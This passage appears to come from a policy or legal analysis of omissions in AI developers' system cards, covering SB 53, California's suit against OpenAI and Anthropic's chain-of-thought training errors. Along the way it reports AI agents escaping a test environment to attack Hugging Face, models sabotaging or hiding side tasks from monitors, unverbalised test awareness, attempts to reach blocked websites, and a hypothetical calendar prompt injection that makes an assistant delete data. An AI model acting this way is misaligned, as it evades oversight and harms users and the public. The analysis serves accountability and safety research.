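The first public dispute under SB 53 concerned OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which accompanied a coding model released on February 5. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber evaluations.

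*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The group argued that a High rating in cybersecurity required special safeguards against misalignment, meaning model behaviour that the developer did not intend, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

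OpenAI had tried to address this issue in a note in the card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability needed the safeguards. It said it meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

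A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. The spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, which test related abilities, and that the company's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, disagreed that the framework was ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

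If there was an omission, it was in the framework, because OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the card. If OpenAI had always intended autonomy to be a condition, it left out of the published rule a condition that determined whether the rule applied. That omission would be material, since OpenAI's compliance could depend on it. OpenAI may have made an innocent drafting mistake, but readers who relied on the framework before February would have expected safeguards that OpenAI did not consider necessary.

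If OpenAI added the condition later, the note changed the framework instead of explaining it. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Counted from the card's publication, that deadline would have been March 7. A promise to revise the wording in a future version would not have met the deadline unless OpenAI published that version by then. The deadline would not apply if the note only clarified what the framework already meant.

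### What the evidence on autonomy shows

Even on its own reading of the framework, OpenAI needed to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for this and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, especially since an earlier, less capable model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

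A challenger could also use results from the card itself. OpenAI found that GPT-5.3-Codex kept making progress through many steps in simulated network attacks, "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, scored it 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and warned that the gain may weaken safety arguments that rely on a model being unable to do harm.

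Other results support OpenAI. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. Apollo gave the model short sabotage tasks and told it to do harm, so these tasks did not test whether it would hide sabotage in real work. The tests establish that the model was getting better at long tasks, but OpenAI had set no threshold for autonomy, so this improvement does not give a clear answer about it.

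OpenAI assumed that the model had reached the High level for cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but for autonomy it relied on not yet having evidence that the model had the ability. This difference is partly defensible, because the model had crossed set thresholds in the cyber tests and no equivalent thresholds existed for autonomy. But a developer that treats an ability as absent until a test detects it can avoid extra safeguards by not developing the test.

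Because nobody had a reliable way to measure long-range autonomy, the burden of persuasion could decide the case. The state could lose if it had to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had this capability, and so could OpenAI if it had to prove that the model lacked it.

| Question | What the state would try to show | What OpenAI could answer | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the framework require? | High cyber capability was enough to trigger the safeguards | Autonomy was always a condition | The published framework, and OpenAI's drafts and internal guidance |
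| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | It did, or OpenAI had no sound basis for denying it | Proxy tests and experts found that it did not | Published results, and OpenAI's unpublished tests and expert assessments |
| Were adequate safeguards in place? | OpenAI's monitoring could not prevent harm | The framework did not require these safeguards | The system card, and OpenAI's monitoring logs |
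| Did OpenAI mislead readers about compliance? | Its claim to have complied was materially misleading | The claim was reasonable and made in good faith | Public statements, and messages about when staff noticed the ambiguity |

Outsiders can use the framework's published text to argue about what it required. OpenAI monitored its employees' use of Codex only after the fact, and it conceded in the card that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. Outsiders can cite that admission, but it would help the state only if the framework required such safeguards.

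The state would probably find it easier to prove that OpenAI broke its framework than that it misled anyone. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, and the good-faith exception covers only statements. If a court decided that High cyber capability alone triggered the safeguards, OpenAI's honest belief in a different reading might not excuse the violation.

### What happened next and who holds the evidence

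In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. No enforcement action over the accusation appears to have become public since. The office's silence does not show that OpenAI complied, because investigators may still be working or may have decided the case was too small or too hard to prove.

California did sue OpenAI over a different matter. The state opened a formal investigation after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for more information. The state sued on November 16, and the caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites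 the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53.

The complaint shows how public assurances can become the basis for a case about omissions. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while it failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If the state proves this, the assurances were at best half-truths, but to prove it the state needs to know what OpenAI's staff saw and when.

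The Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's position that the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and published detailed technical and independent reports. A judge has not yet assessed either side's claims.

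Employees are another possible source of information when a state with subpoena powers says it cannot get the documents it needs. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report to the Attorney General that they have reasonable cause to believe their company broke the disclosure rules. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so someone hired temporarily to run tests would have less reason to come forward.

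### The European rule on withheld evidence

American courts may draw an unfavourable conclusion about a party that suppresses evidence. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive goes further by requiring courts to presume a product defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it was obliged to provide. Member states must apply the directive to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The old rules still cover earlier products, although a substantial software update after that date can bring a product under the new ones.

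The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or through the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for defects the software causes.

Suppose a private customer in Germany connects Wren to her calendar. Hidden instructions in a meeting invitation make Wren delete her family's emails and photographs. She sues Larkfield and presents the invitation and a log of the deletions, which make her claim plausible. The court can then order Larkfield to disclose relevant evidence it holds, including its calendar tests, if the order is necessary and proportionate and protects trade secrets.

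If Larkfield refuses, the court presumes that Wren is defective. Larkfield can still rebut that presumption, for instance by proving that Wren was secure and that the customer's other software deleted the files. If Larkfield complies, the customer receives the 71% result and can use it to argue that Wren was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Larkfield therefore gains little by continuing to hide the test.

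The claimant still has to prove her damage and that the defect caused it. But courts must presume causation if a defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If technical complexity makes the defect or causation excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, courts must presume either or both where the claimant shows they are likely. This could help someone harmed by a model whose behaviour not even its developer can fully explain.

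Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the law firm that relied on Larkfield's card could not. The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exclusions for property and data that people use professionally. A leak of confidential messages would not be enough by itself.

The presumption applies when a defendant withholds evidence in court, so a gap in a system card does not trigger it either. The court then presumes a defect in the product, not an omission in the document. But the card can still affect the case, because courts consider how a manufacturer presented a product when they decide how safe people could expect it to be.

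A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, unless national law excludes this defence. Larkfield could not use the defence for email threads that mix two languages, since anyone could have tested them. It might use it for an attack that exploited a kind of weakness unknown to science when Larkfield last controlled the product.

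### Sorting omissions by importance and knowledge

An omission is easiest to challenge when the developer knew the missing fact and had published a statement that was misleading without it. The less certain the developer's knowledge, the more the dispute concerns what it should have tested rather than what it concealed. The table applies this to versions of Larkfield's card, using American rules on misleading statements except where it cites another law.

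| What the developer knew | Omission that would change a reader's decision | Omission that would not |
|---|---|---|
| It knew the fact and published a statement that the fact qualifies | Larkfield reports 98% resistance but hides a reliable 71% result with a calendar. This is a half-truth and the strongest case for a challenger. | Larkfield rounds 98.2% to 98%. |
| It knew the fact and published nothing on the subject | Larkfield does not mention prompt injection and hides both results. This is a pure omission, which a challenger can attack if a law requires the result or the silence is unfair. | Larkfield hides a test of an abandoned prototype that shares nothing with Wren. |
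| It had a result but sincerely doubted it | Larkfield hides the 71% result because it suspects a fault. The case depends on how likely the fault was and whether Larkfield should have repeated the test. | Larkfield hides a run that crashed before producing any data. |
| It could have found the fact but did not look | Larkfield never tests email threads that mix two languages. It has concealed no result, but a general claim that Wren is reliable may still be misleading. | Larkfield never tests Wren with a calendar program that none of its customers use. |
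| Nobody could have found the fact at the time | Attackers later exploit a kind of weakness unknown to science when Larkfield released Wren. The card was not misleading, and EU law may excuse Larkfield from liability. | Researchers later discover a harmless quirk in how Wren orders its drafts. |

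## Errors and incidents disclosed after publication

When a developer admits to a mistake in a card it published months earlier, this proves that the card was incomplete. It proves concealment only if someone at the company knew about the mistake when the card came out, so judging the omission requires knowing when the mistake was discovered and when the card was published.

Suppose Larkfield publishes Wren's card on March 1 and announces on May 1 that faulty test software had inflated the 98% figure. If an engineer found the fault on April 20, the card was wrong but Larkfield had concealed nothing. If the engineer reported it on February 20, Larkfield published a figure it had reason to doubt. Even if the engineer told only a manager who had no part in writing the card, the company had the information and would have to explain why nobody passed it on.

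New customers also keep reading the card on Larkfield's website after April 20. Larkfield had no reason to correct the figure during the first seven weeks, but it could have corrected it on any of the eleven days before its announcement. California's good-faith exception would probably depend on the same dates, since a statement that was reasonable in March may be unreasonable once an engineer has disproved it.

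### How Anthropic's scoring programs came to read the chain of thought

During reinforcement learning, a program scores each of a model's attempts at a task, and the model learns from the scores. Developers who want to use the chain of thought as evidence about a model try to keep it out of the scoring program's input. Anthropic says it does this too, but its scoring programs read the chain of thought during the training of several models.

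The earliest of these cases concerns Claude Opus 4. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes it in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought). Redwood thinks the cause was confusion about priorities, because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid training on the chain of thought. Redwood credits Anthropic and METR with clarifying the matter.

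Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On December 5, the company added a paragraph stating that the model's reinforcement learning had included no rewards or penalties based on its reasoning text. It said the same of two smaller models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed a technical error in which the scoring process took the reasoning text into account in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly late in training. All of these episodes involved a simulated user who wanted a long report on a topic related to misuse.

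The next disclosure was much larger. It appeared in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 7, 2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company offered only to selected customers. Anthropic wrote that a technical error had given scoring code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Anthropic said the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but gave no percentage for either.

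A reader's comment under Redwood's post puts the share for the next model, Opus 4.7, at 7.8%. The figure had fallen to roughly 0.1% by May 28, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 appeared.

### Why this matters to someone who relies on the reasoning text

If a scoring program can read a model's reasoning, it may give a lower score whenever the model writes that it is about to cheat. The model can respond by cheating less, or by continuing to cheat without writing about it. Either response raises the score and makes the reasoning look cleaner.

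Suppose Wren cuts a corner in 10 of every 1,000 drafts and mentions this in its reasoning in 8 of them. A monitor that reads the reasoning flags those 8 and passes 992 drafts, 2 of them bad. Larkfield then accidentally trains Wren on its reasoning, and Wren mentions the problem in only 2 of the 10 cases. The monitor now passes 998 drafts, 8 of them bad. A draft that passes is about four times as likely to be bad as before, yet Larkfield could report that flagged drafts had fallen by three quarters.

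Readers therefore need to know about the training error to interpret the monitoring result. If a card reported the decline in flagged drafts but left out the error, the report would be accurate but misleading.

Anthropic does not know whether the error had a significant effect. In some cases the chain of thought reached preference models, which judge the quality of an answer, and Anthropic accepts that this "would have applied some supervision" to the reasoning. One commenter under Redwood's post argues that the affected tasks had answers a program could check, so the model's reasoning would not have changed its score. Another replies, in a view closer to Anthropic's description, that a scoring model might mark down a stated plan to cheat even if it mainly checks whether the task is finished.

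Tests of the models don't settle the question either. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Anthropic found that the success rate on transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Another test measures how well a model follows instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. A model that is good at this may be better at hiding things from a monitor. Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.8 card that this ability peaked with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, both of which the error had affected, and then declined.

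This pattern is consistent with the exposure having done some harm, but Opus 4.7 does not fit it well. If the 7.8% figure is right, Opus 4.7 had almost as much exposure as Mythos Preview, yet its ability to control its reasoning had already begun to decline. The commenter who gave that figure also notes that cutting the exposure to 0.1% in Opus 4.8 made no significant difference to its success at hiding side tasks.

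Models can also acquire habits from earlier models. Opus 4.6 began its training for reasoning by imitating text that came largely from Opus 4.5. Anthropic says this chain of imitation goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A card that correctly reports no exposure for one model may therefore omit some of what shaped how that model writes its reasoning.

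### What Anthropic knew when it published

The dates below show which documents proved incomplete and whether the public evidence establishes that Anthropic knew at the time.

| Date | What Anthropic published | What emerged later | Evidence that it knew when it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2025 | Opus 4.5 had no rewards or penalties based on reasoning text | Anthropic did not name Opus 4.5 among the models affected by the April error | No known error to conceal |
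| February 2026 | An error affected under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes | Another error had also affected Opus 4.6 | None public |
| April 7, 2026 | An error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes, and also Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A reader reported 7.8% for Opus 4.7 | Anthropic knew of the error and disclosed it |
| May 28, 2026 | Errors affected about 0.1% of Opus 4.8's episodes | No correction to this figure in the June 3 changelog | Anthropic knew of the errors and disclosed them |

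The Opus 4.6 card is the clearest example of a document that a later discovery showed to be incomplete. Readers in February would have concluded that the scoring process had seen the reasoning text in fewer than one episode in 10,000. The error disclosed in April was probably material, because it could help explain another result in the card. On SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, but Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time. Anthropic suggested that models might fail to mention side tasks because they had learned from older models' reasoning or sometimes did their thinking in the answer itself. Readers in February could not consider the error as another possible explanation.

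Nothing public shows that Anthropic knew about that error in February. The company described the error without saying when anyone found it. Redwood writes that it went unnoticed for a long time, which would make the omission innocent, but Redwood was also relying on what Anthropic had published. The error was found by April 7 at the latest. A dated bug report or change to the training code could show whether it was found before or after the February card.

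A company trying to hide the larger error would have had little reason to disclose the smaller one, which affected 0.01% of episodes, so the disclosure is some evidence for an innocent explanation. But Anthropic also learned from the smaller error that reasoning text could leak into scoring, which gave it more reason to check the rest of its training tasks. The strongest criticism supported by the public evidence is that Anthropic should have found the larger error sooner.

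### Whether Anthropic's processes were adequate

Redwood counts the April error as at least the second independent incident and argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the first. It worries mainly about later models, because developers will hand more of AI development to AI systems, which may miss mistakes like these or cause them on purpose, and people will have less time to check. If a company cannot ensure that it trains a model as planned, its safety assessments may give false confidence.

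In an appendix that it calls wild speculation, Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of one person's work, and a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty training tasks a couple of person-weeks. One method is to look at exactly what the scoring program receives in 100 random episodes. If 8% are faulty, the chance of seeing at least one is

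1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

The same check would be much less likely to catch the rarer errors. Its chance would be about 10% if 0.1% of episodes were faulty, as in Opus 4.8, and about 1% if 0.01% were. To have a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 0.1% of episodes, the reviewer would need about 3,000 random episodes. Sampling a few episodes from every type of task would be more efficient, because the faults occurred in particular types. The reviewer would also need to know that the reasoning text was supposed to be absent, and Redwood suspects that miscommunication about this was part of the problem.

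Engineers can also check without a human reader by taking a finished episode, changing only the reasoning text and running the scoring program again. If the score changes by more than it normally varies between runs, the program must be reading the reasoning. A commenter adds that software companies routinely run automatic checks like this before every release. The people suggesting these methods have not seen Anthropic's systems, but the methods are ordinary enough to make the criticism credible.

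Anthropic disclosed the errors itself, as its defenders can point out, and Redwood thanks it for this and hopes it will continue. In the April report, Anthropic conceded that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflected a standard of rigour that would be "insufficient for more capable future models", though it did not think they posed significant safety risks for Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* brought these errors to the attention of people who would not read the report.

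Self-disclosure also makes comparisons between companies hard. A developer that checks its training carefully and publishes what it finds will appear to make more mistakes than one that does neither. Redwood praises OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of the scoring, an inference based partly on how readily those models state an intention to misbehave. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the models' output, not from a record of OpenAI's training.

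Another reply is that Anthropic did not base its conclusions about risk mainly on the reasoning text. Redwood agrees, and so does not treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic wrote that monitoring a model's reasoning is not generally a reliable way to find out whether the model is attempting something harmful. Evidence separate from the training error supports this caution. Transformer reported that tools that examine a model's internal activity suggested that, in about 29% of test transcripts, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write so in its reasoning.

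Anthropic does make a narrower claim that depends on the text, which is that Mythos Preview cannot carry out long, step-by-step reasoning on a subject without writing about it legibly. It cites tests in which the model did better on difficult tasks when it could reason in writing. It also found that replacing the model's mathematical reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt performance, so the original wording probably did not contain a hidden code.

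Redwood's analysis suggests that this claim may still hold despite the error. Redwood thinks that training on the reasoning text mostly makes a model less inclined to write down reasoning it can do silently, and does little to help it solve hard problems that way. If so, an elaborate hidden plan should still leave traces in the text, but a simple act of dishonesty might not. Anthropic admits that some harmful behaviour, such as subtly doing badly on purpose, may not need much written reasoning. The error therefore most weakens the evidence about behaviour that requires little planning.

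Repeated errors of one type also make later statements on the same subject less credible, even honest ones. Anthropic stated without qualification that Opus 4.5 received no rewards or penalties based on its reasoning text. For Opus 4.6, it wrote that it had "attempted to avoid" any direct influence. The second wording is more cautious, and a developer can support it without checking every episode. A reader deciding how far to trust the Opus 4.5 statement would want to know how Anthropic verified it, particularly since an error later went unnoticed in Opus 4.6.

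### What changelogs record

A changelog is a dated list of the changes a developer has made to a document since publishing it. Anthropic puts one at the front of many of its cards. Most entries are minor, such as a misspelled word, a wrong caption number or inconsistent capitalization in footnotes, but some affect what a reader should believe.

| Date | Document | Change | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
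| November 24, 2025 | Opus 4.5 card | Anthropic had trained the model on public test problems from ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, as well as the public training problems | Readers could have mistaken its public test scores for performance on unseen problems |
| December 5, 2025 | Opus 4.5 card | New paragraph on training and reasoning text | The card gained a specific claim that others can check or contradict |
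| February 10, 2026 | Opus 4.6 card | A promise about "all future models" became one about "all future frontier models" | The promise covers fewer models |
| April 10, 2026 | Mythos Preview risk report | Tests of the training monitor covered one key component, not the full system | The results support a narrower conclusion |
| June 3, 2026 | Opus 4.8 card | "A 1M token limit" became "an unlimited token budget" in a section on teams of agents | The test allowed the agents to process much more text than readers had thought |

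The ARC-AGI-1 correction is the most serious of these for anyone comparing models. The first version said that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training set, and it showed scores from the public test set. In fact, the model's training data had included problems from that test set. Anthropic corrected the statement and replaced the scores in the figure with results from a semi-private set that it had not used in training. The same day's revision also added results from WebArena, which tests how well a model uses websites, so the changelog records new material as well as a correction.

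The April change to the Mythos Preview report is less dramatic but also affects a safety claim. Anthropic had tested whether its monitor would notice a model exploiting loopholes in its training tasks, and about 90% of the examples triggered a serious warning. The revision made clear that this figure describes only one key part of the monitor. The test did not measure whether the rest of the system would catch more cases or fail to pass on warnings.

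### The two versions of the Opus 4.6 card

In the first version of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic said it had promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities. The February 10 revision added the word "frontier", meaning the most advanced models. A small, specialised model that beat Opus 4.5 might need a report under the first wording but not under the second.

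Anthropic said it made the change to match the promise in the Opus 4.5 card accurately, but the revised sentence still leaves out the word "clearly". The original promise referred to future frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's capabilities, so a frontier model that was only slightly better would need a report under the revised wording but perhaps not under the original. The mistake makes the promise look broader than it was, so it is unlikely to have been a deliberate attempt to weaken the promise.

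The other changes in the revised version are smaller. Anthropic corrected a score on MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text, from 70.7% to 70.6%, and changed "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified", a computer-use benchmark. It also added links to the sabotage risk report, which it published the same day. The changelog lists no change to the passage on training errors. A reader with only this version of the card would know about the error affecting under 0.01% of episodes, but would have to find a risk report on a different model to learn about the other error.

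Anthropic quoted both the old and new wording of the February promise in its changelog, so a reader could follow the change without a copy of the first version. For the April risk report, the company said it had "updated" several passages to clarify them but did not quote the old text. A reader needs both versions to judge whether such a clarification was really a correction, so outsiders who rely on a card should save a copy when they read it.

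Other developers also date some of their changes, as OpenAI did with its GPT-5.4 card and Google DeepMind does in its index of model cards. Readers can see from a date that they may have an old version, but without the old wording or a description of the change, they cannot tell whether the developer corrected a typo or withdrew a safety claim.

Even a detailed changelog usually omits when the developer discovered the problem. A reader applying the test to a correction would need the date of discovery, the date of the correction and the other documents that contained the same mistake. A developer could add this in one line. If Anthropic had included it in April for the scoring error, readers could have seen immediately whether anyone knew about the error when the Opus 4.6 card came out.

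### Looking for omissions before publication

Before publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section, which covers whether Opus 4.8 has undesirable goals or habits. The reviewing model could also read many of the company's internal discussion channels, including most of the discussion of this assessment. Anthropic asked it to compare the draft with those discussions and look for material misrepresentations or important concerns that the draft left out.

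This review comes close to directly checking whether a document is knowledge-complete, because it compares the draft with what staff were saying at the time. The reviewing model judged the draft "broadly accurate and candid" and found no false statements or bad-faith omissions, but it found places where the draft could have reflected the internal understanding more fully. Anthropic had written that Opus 4.8's habit of speculating about how a grader would score it did not affect its outward behaviour. The reviewing model objected that no test specifically looked for a model gaming its training. Anthropic published the review and agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

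The method has weaknesses. Anthropic chose the reviewing model, wrote its instructions and decided which channels it could read. The instructions also allowed the draft to leave out commercially sensitive information and claims that staff could not yet support. When Anthropic did not tell the model to ignore earlier reviews, the model found the one for Opus 4.7 and produced a very similar review, which would add little assurance to the first.

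A check of internal discussions also cannot find a problem that nobody has discussed. Even a perfect search of Anthropic's messages would have missed the larger scoring error if no one had noticed it by February. But if someone had mentioned the error in an obscure channel, the search might have let the company correct the Opus 4.6 card before publication.

### Incidents during testing and use

Sometimes a model shows problems in use that its developer's tests missed. In the Mythos Preview risk report, Anthropic quotes the model's system card on its decision to start using the model internally: "We were not aware of the level of risk that the model posed". The most worrying behaviour in the early trial appeared when staff used the model in complicated settings, not in the company's test suite. Anthropic then added training tasks that penalised actions such as gaining unauthorised access.

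A card based only on the test suite would have left out this behaviour without anyone concealing it. Anthropic could include the findings because it ran the internal trial before releasing the model to customers. After such a trial, a developer cannot claim to be unaware of what its staff saw, so leaving it out of the release card would be much harder to excuse.

In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic disclosed at release that the model had occasionally tried to reach websites that its test network was meant to block, and that some attempts had succeeded. Anthropic found this in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. If a similar incident became public later, a reader could not fairly say that Anthropic had hidden the possibility, though the card might still have understated how often such incidents happened or how serious they could become.

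OpenAI's case is harder to judge because the facts are in dispute. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, four months after the company published its GPT-5.4 card. The attack alone cannot show that the card omitted something OpenAI knew in March. A challenger would need evidence that staff had already seen warning signs by then. For a card issued after July, the challenger would ask what OpenAI knew when it published the card and whether that information was relevant to the model described.

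California's complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed such signs, but leaves open which. If staff missed them, OpenAI's assurances about secure testing may have been wrong without being knowingly misleading. But if staff ignored them and the company kept repeating the assurances, it had reason to know that they were false. Dated monitoring alerts could help a court decide which happened. An alert that nobody opened would suggest that staff missed it, while one that a manager read and closed without acting would suggest that they ignored it.

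## What outside reviewers with unpublished material can confirm

A court can order a developer to hand over dated alerts and internal messages, but few disputes about a document reach court. An outside reviewer can see some of the same material much sooner if the developer agrees to share it. The reviewer can then check what a redaction hides and whether the evidence supports the developer's claims. Confirming that nothing important is missing is harder, because the developer usually decides what to share.

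### How METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how such a review works. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) released the public version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, it gave a small team at METR the unredacted text, and it also shared a draft critique by its own stress-testing team. The reviewers could question staff in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document. They asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points.

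METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on February 25. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3, and METR then reviewed the revised version. In both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

METR recommends that people read the first review, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. Someone who read only the revised report and the second review would see fewer problems, but customers who chose Opus 4.6 in February had only the original report.

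### The five redactions

Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version and marked each one. METR assessed them with four tests:

| Test | What the reviewer asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information did the developer remove, and how much? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Is the public reason for each redaction accurate? | Mostly. Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four, but one of these was only commercially sensitive. It attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added operational security. |
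| Balance | Do the developer's interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes for all five, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Does a hidden passage affect any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | The redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions |

The materiality test is narrower than the one American courts use, because it is based on the reviewer's disagreements rather than on what a reasonable reader would want to know. A hidden passage could matter a great deal to readers and still pass the test if the reviewer agreed with the developer about it. The balance test would probably catch such a passage, because it takes into account what the public would learn.

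All four tests apply only to passages that the developer wrote and then removed. In private correspondence, Anthropic also gave METR information that appears in neither version of the report. METR states that it did not review whether Anthropic should have included each piece of that information. METR assessed all five marked gaps, but its review gives readers no assurance about unmarked ones.

If Larkfield gave a reviewer an unredacted copy of its card, the calendar run would be missing from that copy too. The reviewer could compare the two versions line by line, approve every redaction and never learn that resistance had fallen to 71%. To find the run, the reviewer would have to ask which tests Larkfield had left out, or search its test logs.

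### What the review changed

After Anthropic's revision, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its list. METR calls an issue significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion. One significant issue was that Anthropic had argued as if dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, although they might also arise at other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic had not explained clearly enough which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Ideally, the explanation would be in a form that someone could test.

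METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on one of Anthropic's four general claims, that its training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals. METR remained uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide such goals from Anthropic's tests. It thought the model could probably recognise many test scenarios as artificial, and that Anthropic had not investigated how this affected the model's behaviour.

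Anthropic settled other issues by answering METR privately, which helps readers less. METR's first review lists three of them. In one case, Anthropic had not stated how well the model performed on a test called Subversion Strategy. It told METR that performance was low and then added information to the report. Another issue was why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained the cause to METR, which dropped its objection, but readers of the review learn only that METR was satisfied.

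A review can also make private answers public. METR disclosed that Anthropic's scan for power-seeking in its training environments had failed on 4% of them, and that Anthropic staff had done a basic check of those. This largely answers the worry that the worst environment was among that 4%.

METR also disclosed that Anthropic's SHADE-Arena experiments on hidden side tasks had methodological problems. Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. This made the model seem slightly less dangerous, but it also made METR more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

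A reviewer can also notice that a claim has disappeared since an earlier report. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic assumed that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. METR objected that the 2026 report no longer listed this assumption among the claims it depended on. Anthropic also dropped a ninth risk pathway from the 2025 report, leaks that sabotage the developer. METR did not mention this change in its list of issues, and it accepted that low risk on the other eight pathways meant low risk overall.

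### The staff survey

Anthropic needed to know whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The model did too well on most of the automated tests for them to settle this, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In the sabotage report, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and supporting software.

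According to the system card, three of the 16 had at first said it was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and afterwards reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR considered the phrase "0 of 16" somewhat overstated and was concerned that the follow-up might have pressured staff to change their answers.

Following up only with people who gave one answer can distort a count even if nobody feels pressure. Suppose 4 of 16 employees think a model meets the threshold, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Then 3 of those 4 and 3 of the other 12 answer yes, for a total of 6. If the company questions only these 6, the 3 who said yes by mistake correct themselves and the count falls to 3. This is below the true figure of 4 because the company never questions the employee who said no by mistake.

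METR returned to the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which examined another Anthropic document that relied on the survey. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations for this review. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a no because they were "clearly answering something different". METR rated this a significant issue and suggested reporting fifteen negative answers and one missing answer.

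In March, METR itself wrote that all five changed their answers. At the time, its reviewers had the unredacted report and replies to more than two dozen questions, but the mistake emerged only when METR received details of the follow-ups. A reviewer who checks one of a developer's documents against another can therefore repeat the developer's error.

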